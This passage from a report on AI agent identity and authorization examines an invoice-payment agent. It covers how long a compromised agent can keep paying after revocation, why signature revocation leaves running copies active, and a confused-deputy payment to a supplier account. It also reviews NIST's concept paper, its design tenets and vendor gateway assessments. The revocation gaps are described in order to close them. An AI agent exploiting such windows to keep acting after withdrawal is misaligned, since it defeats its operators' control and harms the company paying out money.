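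Let *T* be the lifetime of a token and *C* the lifetime of the cached policy. If an administrator does both and the gateway checks the token and the policy at every call, either one can stop the agent, so the longest remaining time is

min(*T*, *C*) = min(300, 60) = 60 seconds

In the last row, the delays add up. The authorization server may still be using the old policy at 12:01, and can issue one more token just before it fetches the new one. That token is valid until 12:06:

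*T* + *C* = 300 + 60 = 360 seconds

The 300-second figure assumes that SPIRE stops issuing SVIDs immediately and that no exchanged token outlasts the SVID it was exchanged for. If the authorization server gives each new token a full 300-second lifetime, the agent can exchange its last SVID just before that SVID expires and continue for almost 600 seconds.

If the agent makes one payment of 2,000 euros every two seconds, it can pay out 60,000 euros in 60 seconds and 360,000 euros in 360 seconds. The flow rule still restricts these payments to accounts on file, but a dishonest supplier may own one of those accounts. A daily total in the payment server would set a much lower limit.

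Revoking the signature is a poor way to stop an agent. SUSE's *Signature verifier policies* describes a cache that keeps the results of signature checks for 60 seconds, so with such a system a new copy of the agent could start up to a minute after the revocation. The revocation also doesn't stop copies that are already running, because the deployment system doesn't check them again. SPIRE will keep renewing their SVIDs as long as the registration entry still matches, and the 60- and 300-second countdowns never start.

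Shortening the lifetimes helps, but with a five-second cache, each gateway would fetch the policy 17,280 times a day instead of 1,440. With very short tokens, even a brief outage of the authorization server would stop all agents. It is usually better for the gateway to apply an administrator's block without waiting for the cache to expire. The gateway should also close the agent's open connections, since software normally verifies an X.509-SVID only when a connection begins.

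Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* (2026) reports that guidance from AWS and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, advises companies to revoke credentials, suspend sessions and block outgoing traffic at the same time. Blocking outgoing traffic matters because a compromised agent may still hold data it has read. The guidance also proposes measuring "attack surface minutes", which is how long a weakness stays open to attack before controls contain it. Help Net Security remarks that the metric is in minutes, while agents act in milliseconds. For the invoice agent, the number of payments it could make in that time may be a more useful measure.

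### NIST's concept paper

In February 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence asked for comments on a possible project about agent identity. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, list the standards they might use and the questions they want answered. Their paper covers most of the condition for a call:

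| Part of the condition | In the concept paper |
|---|---|
| Signed manifest | None of the listed standards provides one |
| Attested identity | SPIFFE and SPIRE, as one possible way to identify agents |
| Binding | A question: should identities be tied to specific hardware, software or organisational boundaries, and how? |
| Policy | OAuth and Next Generation Access Control |
| Delegation | Linking user identities to agents, with OAuth for passing on rights |
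| Flow rule | Tracking where prompts and other inputs came from, to inform decisions about an agent's actions |

Next Generation Access Control represents users, objects, their attributes and the rules as one graph. Booth and colleagues consider it suitable for agents partly because events can trigger changes to its rules. They also mention SCIM, a standard for creating, updating and removing accounts across many systems. SCIM could help with withdrawal, because example.org would otherwise have to remove the invoice agent's account from each service separately.

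Booth and colleagues ask whether rules can change automatically when an agent gets access to new tools. In example.org's design, rules shouldn't loosen automatically, because each new tool requires a new signed manifest. This is slow and suits an agent with a fixed task better than a general assistant. Booth and colleagues also ask how to determine least privilege when nobody can predict what an agent will need. Example.org avoids much of that difficulty only because its agent does one job.

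The paper is a request for comments, so it doesn't recommend a design. It limits the first phase to agents inside companies and leaves out external agents from untrusted sources. That scope would cover Example.org's invoice agent but not the haulier's agent it might ask about a delivery.

NIST received about 650 emailed replies, most with dozens of pages of attachments, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. Ryan Galluzzo, one of the paper's authors, said that more commenters wanted to develop existing standards than replace them. Commenters listed SPIFFE and WIMSE among the useful tools. The centre also decided to include consumer agents, where a company has much less control over the machine. In September it outlined a demonstration with agents in software development, according to FedScoop's opinion piece *The zero-trust controls federal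 agencies need for autonomous AI*.

### NIST's design tenets

On 27 October 2026, NIST published ten principles in a blog post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the principles give each agent its own identity, separate from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should become involved when more is at stake. The principles also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try, and call for a record of its actions that it can't alter.

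Much of example.org's design fits this description. The SVID gives the agent its own identity, Ana's token connects a payment to her, and the gateway applies the rules regardless of the model's output. Biometric Update also reports that NIST wants organisations to combine delegation, least privilege, separate policies and deterministic access decisions to guard against confused deputies. The payment to B-9002 shows that these measures also need a rule about the account itself, which an organisation could include in its policy.

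The signed manifest has less support here. Biometric Update's summary covers identity, access, approval and logging but doesn't mention signed configurations, so it isn't evidence that NIST has settled how to bind an identity to an approved prompt. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle. It plans demonstrations for companies and consumers, followed by a practice guide with example implementations. Until then, the principles are useful as a checklist, but vendors can't show that a product complies with them as they could with a technical standard.

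### Designs that someone has built or assessed

Other published designs combine several of the same parts. *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture*, from the consultancy Infosys, combines attestation, short-lived credentials, token exchange and least privilege. Red Hat's demonstration with Alice and `reviewer-ops` combines SPIFFE, token exchange and permission intersection, and the Coalition for Secure AI recommends much the same combination. These designs use similar methods to identify an agent and limit what it does for a user. This is some evidence that the approach is practical, though the designs are hardly independent, since they draw on the same few standards.

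*Agentic Security & Identity* (2026), from the Institute for Ethical AI Alignment & Safety, describes how Alejandro Saucedo deployed his design on a Kubernetes cluster to test it. The setup had two users at the same company, two agents, a tool, a model and a service from another company. Including an outside service makes the test more realistic. A trial like this can show that the parts connect and that a user in one group can't reach another group's data. It is weak evidence about determined attackers because a single designer was testing his own system.

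FIOR, a British company founded in 2025, sells a gateway that identifies agents, controls their permissions and blocks unauthorized actions before they run. Biometric Update's *FIOR AI agent gateway receives UK cyber resilience assessment* reports that the security company NCC Group evaluated 72 of FIOR's claims, using a method from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. By FIOR's account, NCC Group found no claim unmet and had doubts in one area, accessibility.

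The assessment is more independent than a vendor's own test, but it covers less than a buyer might think. It evaluates FIOR's claims about version 26.2 of its product, and Biometric Update's article doesn't report how often attacks succeeded or legitimate work was refused. A gateway could satisfy all 72 claims and still allow a payment to B-9002 if the customer never wrote a rule about accounts.

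Example.org can run a more direct test on its own system before it lets the agent handle real money. It can send the five payments from the earlier table through the gateway, then repeat them with a copied token, a changed prompt and an old manifest. Finally, it can withdraw the agent partway through a run of test payments and count how many still go through.
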